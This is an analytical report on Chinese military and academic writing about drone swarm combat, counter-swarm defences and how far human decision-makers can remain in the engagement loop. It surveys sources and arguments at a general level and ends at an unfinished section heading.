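# Swarm-against-swarm combat and the human role in Chinese military writing

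## Swarms, decision loops and the Chinese texts that discuss them

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions, so nobody has to fly each one separately. Chinese writers call it 无人机集群 (drone cluster) or 蜂群 (bee swarm). Academics, defence engineers and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) have written at length about how to use swarms and how to stop them. Some of this writing covers combat between swarms, where decisions may have to be made in seconds or less. The writers disagree about what a person can still usefully do in such a fight.

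A swarm requires coordination among its drones as well as numbers. In May 2021 the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), reported a test of a launcher that could put up to 200 fixed-wing drones into the air. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the Air Force Command College, told viewers that the test was a very important step towards a "true swarm", so he evidently thought the PLA did not have one yet. Ditter (2025) describes the broadcast in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a survey for the American research organisation CNA. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state firm that ran the test, now makes a similar distinction. Global Times' *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* summarises an article of September 2026 in which the firm cautioned that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive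 without being effective in combat. CETC defines a swarm by "collective emergence", meaning that the group's behaviour arises from exchanges among its members. Each drone passes on what it senses, software divides up the tasks, and the survivors divide them again after losses or jamming.

Counter-swarm defence covers every measure to detect, disrupt or destroy an attacking swarm. According to Ditter, Chinese writers sort these measures into four functions: detection, soft kill (such as jamming), hard destruction and camouflage. A defender can also send up its own swarm. Swarm-against-swarm combat is a fight in which a defending swarm tries to intercept an attacking swarm, or two swarms contest the same airspace.

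That kind of fight seems to be at the limit of what Chinese industry claims it can do. CETC says that China has fully mastered formation changes, path planning and dynamic task allocation for large fixed-wing swarms. It says engineers are still exploring "adaptive game optimization under adversarial conditions", which roughly means changing tactics while the enemy changes theirs. A firm that sells swarms has little reason to understate what they can do, so this admission deserves some weight.

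Chinese authors discuss swarms and decision loops under the heading of intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's term for warfare shaped by artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. PLA theory defines a "form of war" as an era distinguished by the main technical attributes of its weapons, and intelligentized warfare is the form that follows informatized warfare.

### The decision cycle and the place of the person

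Much of the argument about people and machines uses a model from the American fighter pilot John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). Suppose a commander sends a swarm to defend a bridge against attacking drones. Observing means detecting objects in the air with the swarm's sensors. Orienting means sorting attackers from decoys and estimating where each one is heading. Deciding means assigning defenders to targets, and the defenders then act by ramming, jamming or firing. Each action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. In Boyd's account, the side that completes the cycle faster gains a growing advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.

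Chinese writers expect AI to speed up the decision loop greatly. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports their argument that AI will accelerate the entire cycle, from collecting intelligence through transmitting and processing it to making a decision. It also reports that some of them expect AI to favour whoever moves first. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, reports that strategists predict intelligent drones will accelerate the loop "in unimaginable ways".

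Better sensors and faster data links shorten observation and orientation even when a person still approves every shot. As the other steps shrink, the person's reaction time takes up a larger share of the cycle and eventually becomes the longest part. A machine-speed engagement is one that has passed this point, so that decisions are needed faster than a person can make them one by one.

In a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, Chen and Stewart (2025) list three positions a person can occupy: inside, on top of and outside the decision loop. The Chinese terms for these positions differ by a single character.

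| Position | Chinese term | What the person does | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 人在环中 | Controls the drones directly, or must approve each action | Carry out what the person has ordered or approved |
| Human on the loop | 人在环上 | Watches, and can intervene | Act within set instructions |
| Human outside the loop | 人在环外 | Gives the intent beforehand | Carry out the task from their own reading of the commander's intent |

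At the bridge, an operator in the loop would confirm every interception. A supervisor on the loop would let the swarm attack anything that met preset criteria inside a preset area, but could call it off. With people outside the loop, the commander would order the swarm to keep the bridge open, and software would work out how, perhaps including whether to chase drones that had turned away. A person still supplies the purpose in this last case, so every row of the table describes a fight with some human decision behind it.

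Real arrangements can fit more than one row of the table. A person might approve fire on a whole attacking group and leave the choice of individual targets to the machines, which this report calls raid-level approval. This resembles the human-in-the-loop position at the moment of approval. After that, it resembles human-on-the-loop if the person can still stop the attack, and human-out-of-the-loop if not.

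Published descriptions often leave out how much control the human has. In January 2026, the drone news site DroneXL (2026) relayed a CCTV report about work at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology in which a single soldier controlled more than 200 fixed-wing drones. The drones could switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles by negotiating among themselves, and the soldier commanded effects instead of piloting aircraft. From that description, the soldier might approve each strike, only be able to halt one, or name the desired effect and wait. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, also said that the drones plan their own paths under jamming. If jamming also cuts the link to the operator, a human on the loop may end up outside it partway through the fight.

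### Fighting the engagement and commanding the operation

The word "loop" is often confusing because writers use it for both a single fight and a whole campaign. The engagement loop is the cycle of sensing, judging, choosing a target and acting within a single fight. Command of the operation includes deciding whether to fight at all, where, with what forces, for what purpose and when to stop. An author can take people out of the engagement loop and still keep them in command of the operation.

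Many Chinese accounts of future war roughly match a summary by NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. In it, unmanned systems do most of the fighting at the front while people withdraw to the rear to determine strategy and command campaigns. AI and human officers share decisions, each making up for what the other lacks. Neither the machines' role at the front nor the human role in strategy establishes who approves a shot. Taken alone, the first could suggest that Chinese theorists want machines to run wars, and the second that they insist on human control.

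An unmanned aircraft has no one aboard, but it isn't necessarily autonomous, because a pilot at a distant console may control every movement it makes. The strategists in CSBA's account expect machines gradually to replace human combatants on the front line, which is primarily a prediction about where soldiers will be. Moving soldiers off the battlefield saves lives, but it leaves open whether machines will also replace their judgment.

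DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's own newspaper, argued that drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield-awareness system. They attributed the delay to the need to pass decisions up and down a hierarchy. American analysts responded by doubting that the Communist Party would let officers decide for themselves. This dispute is about which human decides and has no direct bearing on whether a human or a machine should choose the targets in a swarm fight, although both debates start from the speed of drone war.

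### How much authority each text carries

Very little of the Chinese writing on swarms is policy, and the policy that does cover them is general. The Five-Year Plan of March 2021, Ditter notes, calls for the "development of intelligentized weapons and equipment" but sets no rules for using them. The rest of the writing needs to be sorted by publisher and intended audience.

The *Science of Military Strategy* ranks highest among these texts. China's National Defense University released its latest revision in August 2020, and China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook for senior officers on planning and conducting war at the strategic level. The revision added material on intelligentization that the 2017 edition lacked. The textbook is good evidence of mainstream thinking because it shows what the institution wants its future commanders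 to learn, but it does not bind units in the field as a regulation would.

*China Military Science*, the journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, come next. Editors at both work under close political supervision, so the arguments they publish are at least politically acceptable, but each is still the view of the person who signed it. The article on the chain of command, for example, criticises the way the PLA currently works.

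Technical journals rank lower but supply far more of the detail. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, gathered more than 100 articles on military AI from 16 PLA-affiliated academic journals, all published between January 2024 and July 2025. A 2022 article in the *Journal of Ordnance Equipment Engineering*, cited by Ditter, lists the organisations researching swarms, including the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University, which also produce the most authoritative publications. An engineer's affiliation is therefore a poor guide to an article's standing. Engineers who simulate swarm combat usually leave the human operator out of the model to make the mathematics tractable, so the omission should not be read as a recommendation about real combat.

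Television experts' comments and company statements should rank lowest as evidence. Wang Mingliang's remark about a "true swarm" is the opinion of one air force professor on one evening in 2021. The story of the soldier with 200 drones passed from CCTV to the *South China Morning Post*, then to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, then to DroneXL, and qualifications can be lost at each step. Such material is useful as a sign of what the PLA wants the public to see.

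### What the authoritative texts leave out

Chen and Stewart found that the most authoritative Chinese texts praise unmanned warfare without discussing autonomy. A strategist can recommend using large numbers of drones without addressing what the drones may decide. The institute's studies of April 2025 also found no specialised PLA doctrine for countering drones. However, the PLA does not publish its operational regulations, so a search of open sources cannot rule out that such doctrine exists.

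One later publication, Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), disputes the finding about autonomy. Mayer reads the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as a decisive doctrinal turn that codifies AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential to China's strategic outlook. But the book was almost five years old when Chen and Stewart wrote, so a new reading of it cannot show that the PLA has since begun to discuss autonomy. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because Mayer's claim is that the book names autonomy among the technologies of future war, not that it says which decisions a machine may take. The human role in a swarm fight depends on how those decisions are assigned.

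Later evidence on counter-drone doctrine is mostly consistent with the institute's view. Ditter reports that Chinese specialists are still debating which systems, weapons and doctrine they will use in future wars. His paper was published in October 2025 but draws on writing that ends in 2024, so it offers little evidence about change since the spring of 2025. In June 2025 the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #6* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese military writing, carried a "call for drone strategy" among its headlines, which suggests that no such strategy was yet in place. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) describes brigades experimenting with counter-drone measures in November 2026, with analysts warning that duplicated effort could hold them back. Duplication on a scale that outsiders remark on suggests that the brigades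 lack common guidance, though experimentation alone would not, since armies also experiment under settled doctrine.

The evidence for what Chinese military thinkers make of the human role therefore comes from individual officers and engineers, most of them writing in the lower-ranking venues. Some prefer a human supervisor who can step in. Others go further, and it matters whether they say that machines must make the decision. An author who shows that machines would react faster has given a reason to hand them the decision, but the claim that no defence can work while people keep it is much stronger and needs evidence about how long the fight lasts and how well the software judges. Do these authors conclude that human judgment must leave the engagement loop, and if so, why?

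## How Chinese researchers would stop a swarm, and how two swarms would fight

Stopping a swarm takes many decisions, some of which can wait much longer than others. A commander might have minutes to judge whether a distant group of drones is hostile, while an interceptor that has just lost its target must pick another almost at once. People may be too slow to redirect the interceptor but still have time to judge whether the group is hostile. We therefore need to ask, for each step of the defense Chinese researchers propose, whether a person could still make the decision.

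### Why ordinary air defence struggles

Engineers designed most air defences to deal with small numbers of expensive aircraft and missiles that are fairly easy to find on radar. The crew detects a target, tracks it, fires one or two missiles and checks the result. Wu, Qi and Xie (2025), of PLA Unit 63893 in Luoyang, argue in *Research on Anti-UAV Cluster Technology* that swarms pose a huge challenge to traditional air defence because they are effective, hard to wipe out and cheap for what they achieve. They say a swarm can slip past defences to reconnoitre, deceive and jam, saturate a defence, or seal off an area.

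Three years earlier, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had listed the same missions in the same order, plus combined reconnaissance and strike, in *Development status and outlook of UAV clusters and anti-UAV clusters*. Most of them work at an ammunition research institute of Norinco, a state arms maker. They concluded that counter-swarm technology lagged seriously behind swarms. The two lists are so similar that the papers are better evidence of a common view among Chinese specialists than of two independent analyses.

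More recent work explains the difficulty in terms of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. In *Technologies for Intelligent Reconfiguration of Counter-UAV Swarm Kill-Chain*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), from two PLA units in Gansu province, write that a swarm is difficult to defend against because it is hard to detect, costs little, has no central node, and is made up of drones that can decide for themselves.

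Small drones reflect little radar energy, and at low altitude their echoes mix with those of birds, trees and buildings. Defenders therefore tend to detect them late and have less time for every later decision.

A large swarm is hard to stop even when the defender's weapons work perfectly. Suppose the battery guarding a bridge can engage ten drones at once and fifty arrive together. Forty keep flying while the battery fires at the first ten. The Chinese researchers call this a saturation attack.

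The defender can also lose on cost. An interceptor missile may be far more expensive than the drone it destroys, so an attacker can afford to lose many drones to empty the launchers. *2025年无人机热点回眸* (Duan, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of the year's drone developments, describes the fighting in the Red Sea as a cost contest between cheap swarms and advanced shipboard defences. Decoys make the problem worse, because a crew that cannot tell them from armed drones must either fire at both or risk letting a warhead through.

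Finally, a swarm can keep working after heavy losses because the survivors divide the tasks again among themselves. Shooting down the leader of a conventional formation may leave the others without direction, but a swarm with no central node doesn't have this weakness. The defender has to check what the survivors can still do, since the number destroyed may be a poor measure of that.

Wang and colleagues want to give the defence the same ability to reorganise. They divide the defender's kill chain into finding, locating, tracking, deciding, striking and assessing, and propose that software should rebuild it as conditions change. If cloud blocked a laser, for example, the software might pass the target to a gun. A person who had approved the laser might not have approved the gun, because its shells fall back to the ground, so the approval would have to specify which substitutions the software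 could make.

### The layers of a defence

Chinese authors have taken many of their ideas about counter-swarm defence from other countries. *Research on foreign anti-UAV swarm warfare* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a study from the PLA's Naval Research Institute, calls such research imperative because swarms are becoming more intelligent and closer to real combat use. Ditter also found that China examines how other militaries use swarms to develop its own countermeasures. The layers of defence in these studies therefore show what their authors think possible, but do not establish that the PLA intends to field every one of them.

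At every layer, the defender has to decide while there is still time for the chosen weapon to work. That deadline depends on how far away the defender spots the swarm and how long the weapon takes to have an effect.

**Detection.** The defender must first decide whether the objects on its screens are a hostile swarm. *Development of Counter-UAS Technologies in Low-Altitude Airspace* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the sensors available for civil security: radar, radio monitoring, cameras and other optical devices, and microphones. Each has gaps; radio monitoring, for instance, cannot detect a swarm that isn't transmitting. Duan and colleagues describe a shift towards networks that combine distributed radars with optical and radio sensors, so that one type can detect what another misses.

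This decision can usually wait longest, because the swarm still has to travel from the edge of sensor coverage to the nearest weapon. Duan and colleagues report that entrants in a 2025 Chinese air force contest presented ways to predict a swarm's intentions from its behaviour. They expect such predictions to give the defender a "decision window" for choosing a graded response. A person could use that window for raid-level approval if the sensors had detected the swarm early enough.

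**Jamming and deception.** The defender can block the radio links between drones or send false satellite-navigation signals that lead them off course. Duan and colleagues also describe "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which a system learns how the enemy's drones navigate and communicate, then generates deceptive signals to match. The system might then take control of the drones or scatter them, with little damage to anything else.

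Someone must decide where to jam, on which frequencies, and how much disruption to friendly forces and civilians is acceptable. A person could make most of these choices before the swarm arrives and switch the jammer off if it causes trouble. But a jammer that adapts to each enemy response would have to change its signal too often for a person to approve every version.

Jamming will not necessarily break up a swarm. Duan and colleagues cite a Shanghai Jiao Tong University experiment in which drones flew through forest at 20 metres per second using only their onboard sensors. In tests with several aircraft, the drones coordinated without communicating. Avoiding trees is much simpler than fighting an enemy, but the result weakens the assumption that cutting a swarm's communication links will disable it.

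**Guns and missiles** suit different ranges. Duan and colleagues give the example of the 625, which combines a rapid-fire gun with air-defence missiles and is in service with the PLA's 71st Group Army. The missiles can engage drones farther out, and the gun fires at those that get through.

The crew must decide whether to open fire, which weapon to use and how many missiles to save for a later attack. A missile takes time to reach its target, so the crew has to launch it while the drones are still some way off. The crew can wait longer before firing the gun, but that leaves little time for a second attempt. A person could authorise fire on the whole raid beforehand and let the fire-control computer aim at individual drones. The crew could still stop the gun and spare any drones it had not yet hit, but might be unable to recall a missile already in flight.

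A laser heats one drone at a time until the drone fails. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review laser weapons against swarms in *激光武器反无人机集群作战运用及关键技术*. They write that lasers cost little per use, can switch targets quickly and allow control over the damage. Specialists, they report, consider lasers the most technically feasible directed-energy weapon for this task, but the review identifies two central problems: assigning the laser to targets and judging whether it has done enough damage.

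Both problems arise because a laser attacks drones one at a time, so the next target must be chosen each time the beam is free. If the laser stays on one drone longer than necessary, it has less time for the others, but if it moves on too soon, that drone can still attack. A person might set the priorities, such as attacking the drones closest to the bridge first, but approving each switch would give up much of the laser's speed.

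High-power microwaves affect electronics across an area, and Duan and colleagues regard them mainly as a weapon against saturation attacks. One decision to fire can affect many drones, which suits approval given for a whole raid. The beam affects friendly electronics as well as hostile ones, so the operator has to know what else is in it. The decision to fire can wait until the swarm is close, but it has to come before defending drones fly in among the attackers.

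A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target. A defender could launch many of them across the swarm's expected route and leave them to attack whatever enters the area, like a minefield in the air. This would move the commander's main decisions earlier, to before launch or at the latest before the munitions become active. The commander would have to set the boundaries of the field, the features that identify a target and the time at which the munitions must stop attacking.

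The commander could spend minutes or even hours on these choices if intelligence gave enough warning. Once the enemy entered the field, an attack could begin without another human decision. If the radio link still worked, a person might be able to switch the munitions off, for instance because a friendly aircraft had strayed into the area. Without the link, the only human control would be the instructions the commander had already given.

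**A defending swarm.** Unlike a fixed gun, a swarm can chase attackers that change course. In *Defense Strategy for Suicide Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Sun (2024), of the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute, calls this idea "unmanned against unmanned". Sun proposes a defence of cheap unmanned boats and aircraft with simple communications and some autonomy. They would patrol important areas, quickly confirm suspicious contacts and strike as soon as they found a threat. The attackers in this plan are explosive boats hunting in "wolf packs". Aircraft usually approach much faster, so the plan might not leave enough time to confirm contacts in an air attack.

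Duan and colleagues cite an American precedent for using drones against drones. They say the second phase of Gremlins, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, enabled groups of drones to suppress enemy drones by radio. Gremlins was chiefly meant to launch drones from larger aircraft and recover them in flight, so this claim needs firmer support.

The commander of a defending swarm must decide early whether to launch it, since the interceptors need time to climb and meet the attackers. The commander must also decide where the interceptors may fight and whether they may pursue. After that, the interceptors' targets have to be chosen again every time a drone falls or turns.

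### How a fight between two swarms would unfold

The fullest Chinese account of these later decisions is a civilian paper, *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers work mainly at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and received money from a national research programme. "Incomplete information" means that no drone has a full picture of the enemy, the surroundings or even its own side. Jamming, limited bandwidth, distance, deception and bad weather can all cause these gaps.

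Xue and colleagues divide the fight into four stages based on Boyd's decision cycle, with two tasks in each.

| Stage | Step in Boyd's cycle | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Observe | Judge which side has the advantage; rank the threats |
| Inference of intent | Orient | Predict the enemy's movements; identify their purpose |
| Task planning | Decide | Assign targets; plan routes |
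| Manoeuvre | Act | Attack together; pursue and encircle |

Xue and colleagues give no decision to a human operator at any stage, and they require the drones to be able to judge, plan and decide independently. Readers have to infer from the tasks where a person might still fit. Suppose thirty defending drones take off to meet forty attackers heading for the bridge.

#### Situation assessment

Situation assessment means working out which side has the advantage and which enemies are most dangerous. Each defending drone has data on its own position, height and speed, and on nearby attackers its sensors detect. It can score its angle, speed, distance and height relative to an attacker, then combine the scores using different weights. The result might be that one side has the advantage, that the two are evenly matched, or that neither threatens the other. The drone also ranks the attackers by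 the danger they pose and by their value as targets.

The drones must share their sightings and agree on a common picture, or two drones that see the same attacker from different sides may count it twice. According to Xue and colleagues, researchers have done relatively little work on assessing fights of many against many. Most of the scoring methods they review cover one drone against one opponent and leave out the help either might get from its neighbours.

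They consider newer methods an improvement because calculating the weights objectively largely avoids human subjectivity. But the calculation depends on what the designers count as an advantage. A defending drone may be well placed to shoot down one attacker but badly placed to protect the bridge. Before launch, a person can decide which matters more.

A person could also examine the combined picture while the swarms are still far apart and decide whether the approaching group is hostile. Machine assessments can be put into a form people can use, at least on a small scale. In one study in the review, a scoring system based on air combat geometry allowed a simulated autonomous aircraft to work with human pilots in two-against-two fights.

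#### Inference of intent

Inferring intent means estimating what the enemy will do next and what they are trying to achieve. At the bridge, six attackers suddenly turn north. They might be retreating, acting as decoys or circling to strike from another side. A defending drone can use their type, flight path, height, speed and formation as clues.

A drone that sees only one attacker turn will probably miss the pattern. The defenders need to share tracks over time to see that six drones turned together. They must then quickly agree on what the turn means, or some will chase the northern group while others ignore it.

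Research on single aircraft usually sorts intentions into types such as attack, reconnaissance, feint, surveillance, penetration, defence and electronic jamming. Cooperation adds many more, and one study of cooperating aircraft distinguished twelve tactical intentions. Xue and colleagues say that most existing work does not cover the joint intentions of a swarm. An intelligent enemy may also use jamming, camouflage and deception to mislead observers. The review compares five methods for predicting enemy movement. One allowed for incomplete information and another for complicated movement, but none allowed for both, although a real swarm would present both problems at once.

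A person may be useful at this stage because the sensors don't capture all the relevant facts. The commander may know that friendly drones are returning from the north, or may have orders not to pursue a retreating enemy, and has time to apply this knowledge while the groups are apart. At close range, a person could still judge the purpose of the whole raid but could hardly interpret every turn by every drone.

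Human judgment can also come in earlier, when experts prepare the libraries or probability models that older methods match against an aircraft's behaviour. These experts in effect decide beforehand what an attack looks like. Xue and colleagues doubt that these methods will work well in complex, changing combat.

#### Task planning

Task planning means choosing which drones will attack which targets and what routes they will take. Each defending drone must share its type, remaining energy, weapons and current assignment, because otherwise three drones may pursue one attacker while another attacker flies on unopposed. The routes must avoid dangerous areas and collisions, and sometimes bring several drones to the target at nearly the same time.

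The planning software weighs the expected gain from destroying a target against the likely losses. Its designers or operators can change this balance so that the swarm accepts more or less risk. Whether it is worth losing ten interceptors to stop one attacker depends on what that attacker threatens and what may arrive later. A commander can set a general rule for such decisions before the fight and let the software apply it.

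Xue and colleagues find that most studies of target assignment still use fixed targets. This leaves out the hardest part of this stage, because the attackers at the bridge keep moving and a plan may be out of date as soon as one of them changes course. Xue and colleagues also note that it is hard to get drones of different types to agree when each has only part of the information.

This affects what a person can usefully approve. An operator who approves a list of thirty pairings may have to approve a new list after the next turn. Permission to intercept any member of the raid inside a fixed area would stay valid for longer. The operator could also forbid interceptions above a nearby town, and the software would have to respect that limit each time it replanned.

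#### Manoeuvre

Manoeuvre turns the plan into coordinated movement. The defenders may try to split the enemy formation, or pursue and surround attackers to confine them to a small area for jamming or attack. Xue and colleagues think encirclement mainly suits a side that already has the advantage.

To encircle a target, each drone must know where the target is going and where its neighbours are. It must also share its own movements and role, since a gap on one side could let the target escape. The review compares five studies of encirclement, and only two allow for limited sensing. In the other three, the pursuers have an easier task than they would in combat.

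A person could not steer thirty drones through such a manoeuvre at once. Duan and colleagues report a planner that selected paths within milliseconds in a simulation of a thousand drones, far faster than a person could. A supervisor could still order the swarm to break off or forbid it to cross a certain line. That order would help only if it arrived before the drones struck and the software could stop the manoeuvre without making them collide.

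Then the cycle starts again with fewer drones on each side. If the operator's approval covers the whole raid, it may carry over to the next cycle. But the approval would need a clear end point, such as when the surviving attackers leave the area. Otherwise, the software could keep using permission the commander gave for a different situation.

### What still prevents a dependable defending swarm

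Xue and colleagues conclude that simulated swarms can respond fairly well to changes on the battlefield and handle some gaps in their information. But they say the models remain too simple and the opposing drones adapt poorly. The poor adaptation is a serious weakness for combat research, because a swarm that beats a predictable opponent may do much worse against one that adapts to its tactics.

Each additional drone also increases the computing and communication a swarm needs, and targets become harder to assign as the number of attackers grows. Several groups working together have more possible tactics, but they may compete for the same resources. The defender's own swarm therefore faces some of the difficulties that large numbers create for ordinary air defence.

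Most researchers simplify the problem by giving every drone the same equipment. Real swarms may contain scouts, jammers and armed drones that depend on one another. If an armed drone needs a scout to find its target, the scout must arrive first, and losing it may matter more than losing several armed drones. Xue and colleagues say mixed swarms can perform more varied tasks but require more complex control.

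Real conditions would also make the calculations less reliable. Most experiments in the review use idealised settings that make little allowance for outside interference, broken drones, delayed messages or abnormal behaviour. Many use a two-dimensional space and give the swarm only one task. Some of the same problems would affect a human supervisor, who would see an outdated picture if the drones' reports were delayed.

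Many researchers now use deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Xue and colleagues see great potential in it but list several unsolved problems. A swarm has an enormous number of possible actions, and each drone sees only part of the fight. While one drone is learning, the others change their behaviour too, so a tactic that worked earlier may stop working. It is also hard to tell which drone's action led to a success. Investigators could have the same difficulty establishing which choice led a swarm to attack the wrong target.

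The review was completed in September 2023, so it cannot cover the most recent progress. Three years later, CETC acknowledged that engineers were still exploring how swarms should adapt to an opponent, which suggests that one of the main obstacles remained. Duan and colleagues reported faster planning and better coordination in 2025, but many of their examples come from work such as search and rescue, delivery and flight around obstacles, where no enemy is trying to mislead the drones.

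## The case that people must leave the engagement

Engineers may fix the weaknesses of today's swarms, but human reaction times will stay roughly the same. Some Chinese military writers argue for automating more decisions for this reason. Far fewer say outright that people must leave the engagement loop, and the clearest such demand includes exceptions.

### The argument from speed

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

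1. The enemy's machines sense, judge and act faster than a person can.
2. The side that completes this cycle more slowly loses the fight.
3. A side that waits for a person in every cycle can go no faster than that person.
4. A side that wants to win must therefore hand the decisions within the fight to machines.

Suppose the swarm attacking the bridge changes its plan every second, and the defending operator needs ten seconds to check and approve a new set of interceptions. By the time the operator approves them, the attackers have already dropped the plan those interceptions were meant to counter. More interceptors would not solve this, and neither would more training, which might cut the ten seconds to five but hardly to one.

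The premises of this argument come from different Chinese authors. Two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, argue in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) that AI speeds up Boyd's cycle and so helps a force gain the advantage. That supports using faster software, but the case for removing people also requires the claim that they slow the software down. Dong Jianmin made a claim of that kind in *China National Defense Daily* in February 2019. According to Iida's summary in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the NIDS study of this debate, Dong reasoned that human brains and senses cannot take in large volumes of battle information that change from moment to moment, so a commander who relies on them alone decides too late.

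Some PLA writers expect new weapons to make the delay an even greater disadvantage. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes their idea of "light warfare", which pairs autonomous systems with directed-energy weapons for almost instant attacks. A missile's flight time gives both sides a moment to think. A laser beam arrives at once, so the decision is the main delay left to cut, apart from the time the beam needs to burn through the target.

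Even if every premise is true, the argument applies only to decisions that recur in each cycle, not to those the commander makes once, such as whether to launch the defending swarm. It also works only if the machine's choices are good enough, because a swarm that produces ten bad plans a second may lose the bridge sooner than one that waits for a sound plan. Finally, "must" here means "must, in order to win", and a commander might accept a higher risk of losing the bridge to lower the risk of shooting down an airliner.

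Dong accepted most of the speed argument but still kept a person in the decision. He wanted decision-support software that would analyse the latest situation and prompt the commander to act, and he expected people and machines to decide together.

### Chen Hanghui and the "singularity"

The best-known version of the argument comes from Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. China Military Online published his article "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game" in March 2016, the month Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Kania brought the article to English-speaking readers and named her report after its central idea, a battlefield "singularity" (奇点). She uses the term for the point where the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions in combat.

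In Kania's paraphrase, Chen claims that commanders lose the capacity to take part in every combat decision but keep "ultimate decision-making authority". Machines do most of the fighting, while people remain planners, administrators and commanders. English-language readers could easily mistake this for a stronger claim. Kania compares the arrangement to a human on the loop, but only as an example, so the comparison may be hers and not Chen's.

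Elsewhere in her report, Kania gives her own judgment of how the PLA views taking people out of the loop altogether. She suggests in the executive summary that the PLA might be less averse to this than the American military. Later she writes that some in the PLA recognise it might become necessary, and adds in a note that consensus on the point is unlikely. She attributes the idea of the singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", but her notes to that passage cite only Chen's article.

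On this reading, Chen predicts that people will have to give up individual decisions but expects them to keep overall authority. These positions are in tension, because if the fight exceeds human understanding, a supervisor may be able to stop it but have no good way of knowing when to do so. Someone who takes the singularity literally could therefore argue that Chen should have gone further, but that would extend his argument.

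### One demand and several forecasts

Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences come closest to saying that people must leave the engagement. In an April 2019 article in *PLA Daily*, which Iida summarises, they divided command into tactical, campaign and strategic levels. At the tactical level, they wrote, AI reacts far faster than people, and militaries are already giving it more authority to choose targets and permit attacks. They concluded that automated systems should have command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, to prevent failures caused by slow human reactions.

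This recommendation is far-reaching, because if a machine can permit attacks, no person has to approve fire on a whole raid, let alone on each drone. But the three authors would keep people in direct command when a tactical action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. They would give AI only part of the authority over campaigns. They would reserve final strategic decisions for people, including when to start and end combat, however good the software becomes.

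Those exceptions could cover a great deal. Given the jamming and deception that Xue and colleagues describe, almost any swarm fight would probably count as complex. The first clash of a crisis would almost certainly be politically sensitive. If officers read the exceptions broadly, machines would take command mainly in routine engagements during a war already under way, whereas a narrow reading would let machines decide in most air-defence fights. Iida's summary does not make clear which reading was intended.

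Li Minghai of the National Defense University, also writing in *PLA Daily* that year, went further by predicting that AI might one day make strategic decisions with no human involvement. His prediction depends on advances in neural networks that would give AI a deeper awareness of itself. It has little to do with reaction times, so it adds almost nothing to the case for removing people from swarm fights.

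Accounts of swarm tactics tend to be less explicit about people. Chai Shan, also writing in *PLA Daily* in 2019, described swarm operations in which drones organise themselves, adapt and communicate under the control of algorithms. That implies machine control during the fight but leaves open whether anyone could stop it. China Brief's *Swarms at War* (2017) reported that the PLA expected future swarms to be semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. A semi-autonomous swarm might still wait for human approval before firing. The word "autonomous" also needs care, because Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that Chinese weapons described or advertised that way had grown out of existing drone and missile technology, and that outsiders could not easily judge how sophisticated they were.

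Ma Chao of the National University of Defense Technology gave a more recent forecast in October 2025 in *前方高能!无人机蜂群与突击战车“组队”出击* (CCTV News, 2025), a broadcast about military exercises and an air force counter-drone contest. He recommended more work on mixing crewed and uncrewed forces so that people and machines make up for each other's weaknesses. He thought this could develop into people assisting the drones, and perhaps even into combat by fully autonomous formations. He said counter-drone defences would evolve in step and become "more autonomous" and more intelligent.

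Ma is making a prediction, and a rather hopeful one, since his phrase for the future of these formations, 有望, suggests a welcome prospect. Nothing in the broadcast remarks indicates that people must leave the engagement. He is also more cautious about defence than about attack, saying that the drone formations may become fully autonomous but only that the defences against them will become more autonomous.

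Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of the National Defense University, are less direct in *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?*, an article for *Science and Technology Daily*. They expect counter-drone defence to shift from passive interception to active defence, and "unmanned against unmanned" combat to become normal. Their examples are lasers, microwaves and Merops, an American counter-drone system that uses AI to recognise and lock on to targets, so they mean more than fights between swarms. They also cite unnamed experts who expect the tempo of combat to multiply and "discovery means destruction" to become routine.

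Pei and Shi say nothing about human judgment, so any claim that they want people out of the fight would be an inference. The best support for that claim is the phrase about discovery and destruction, which seems to leave no time for human approval. But the phrase could equally describe a battery whose commander approved fire on the whole raid before the first drone came into range.

### Whether machines fight better than soldiers

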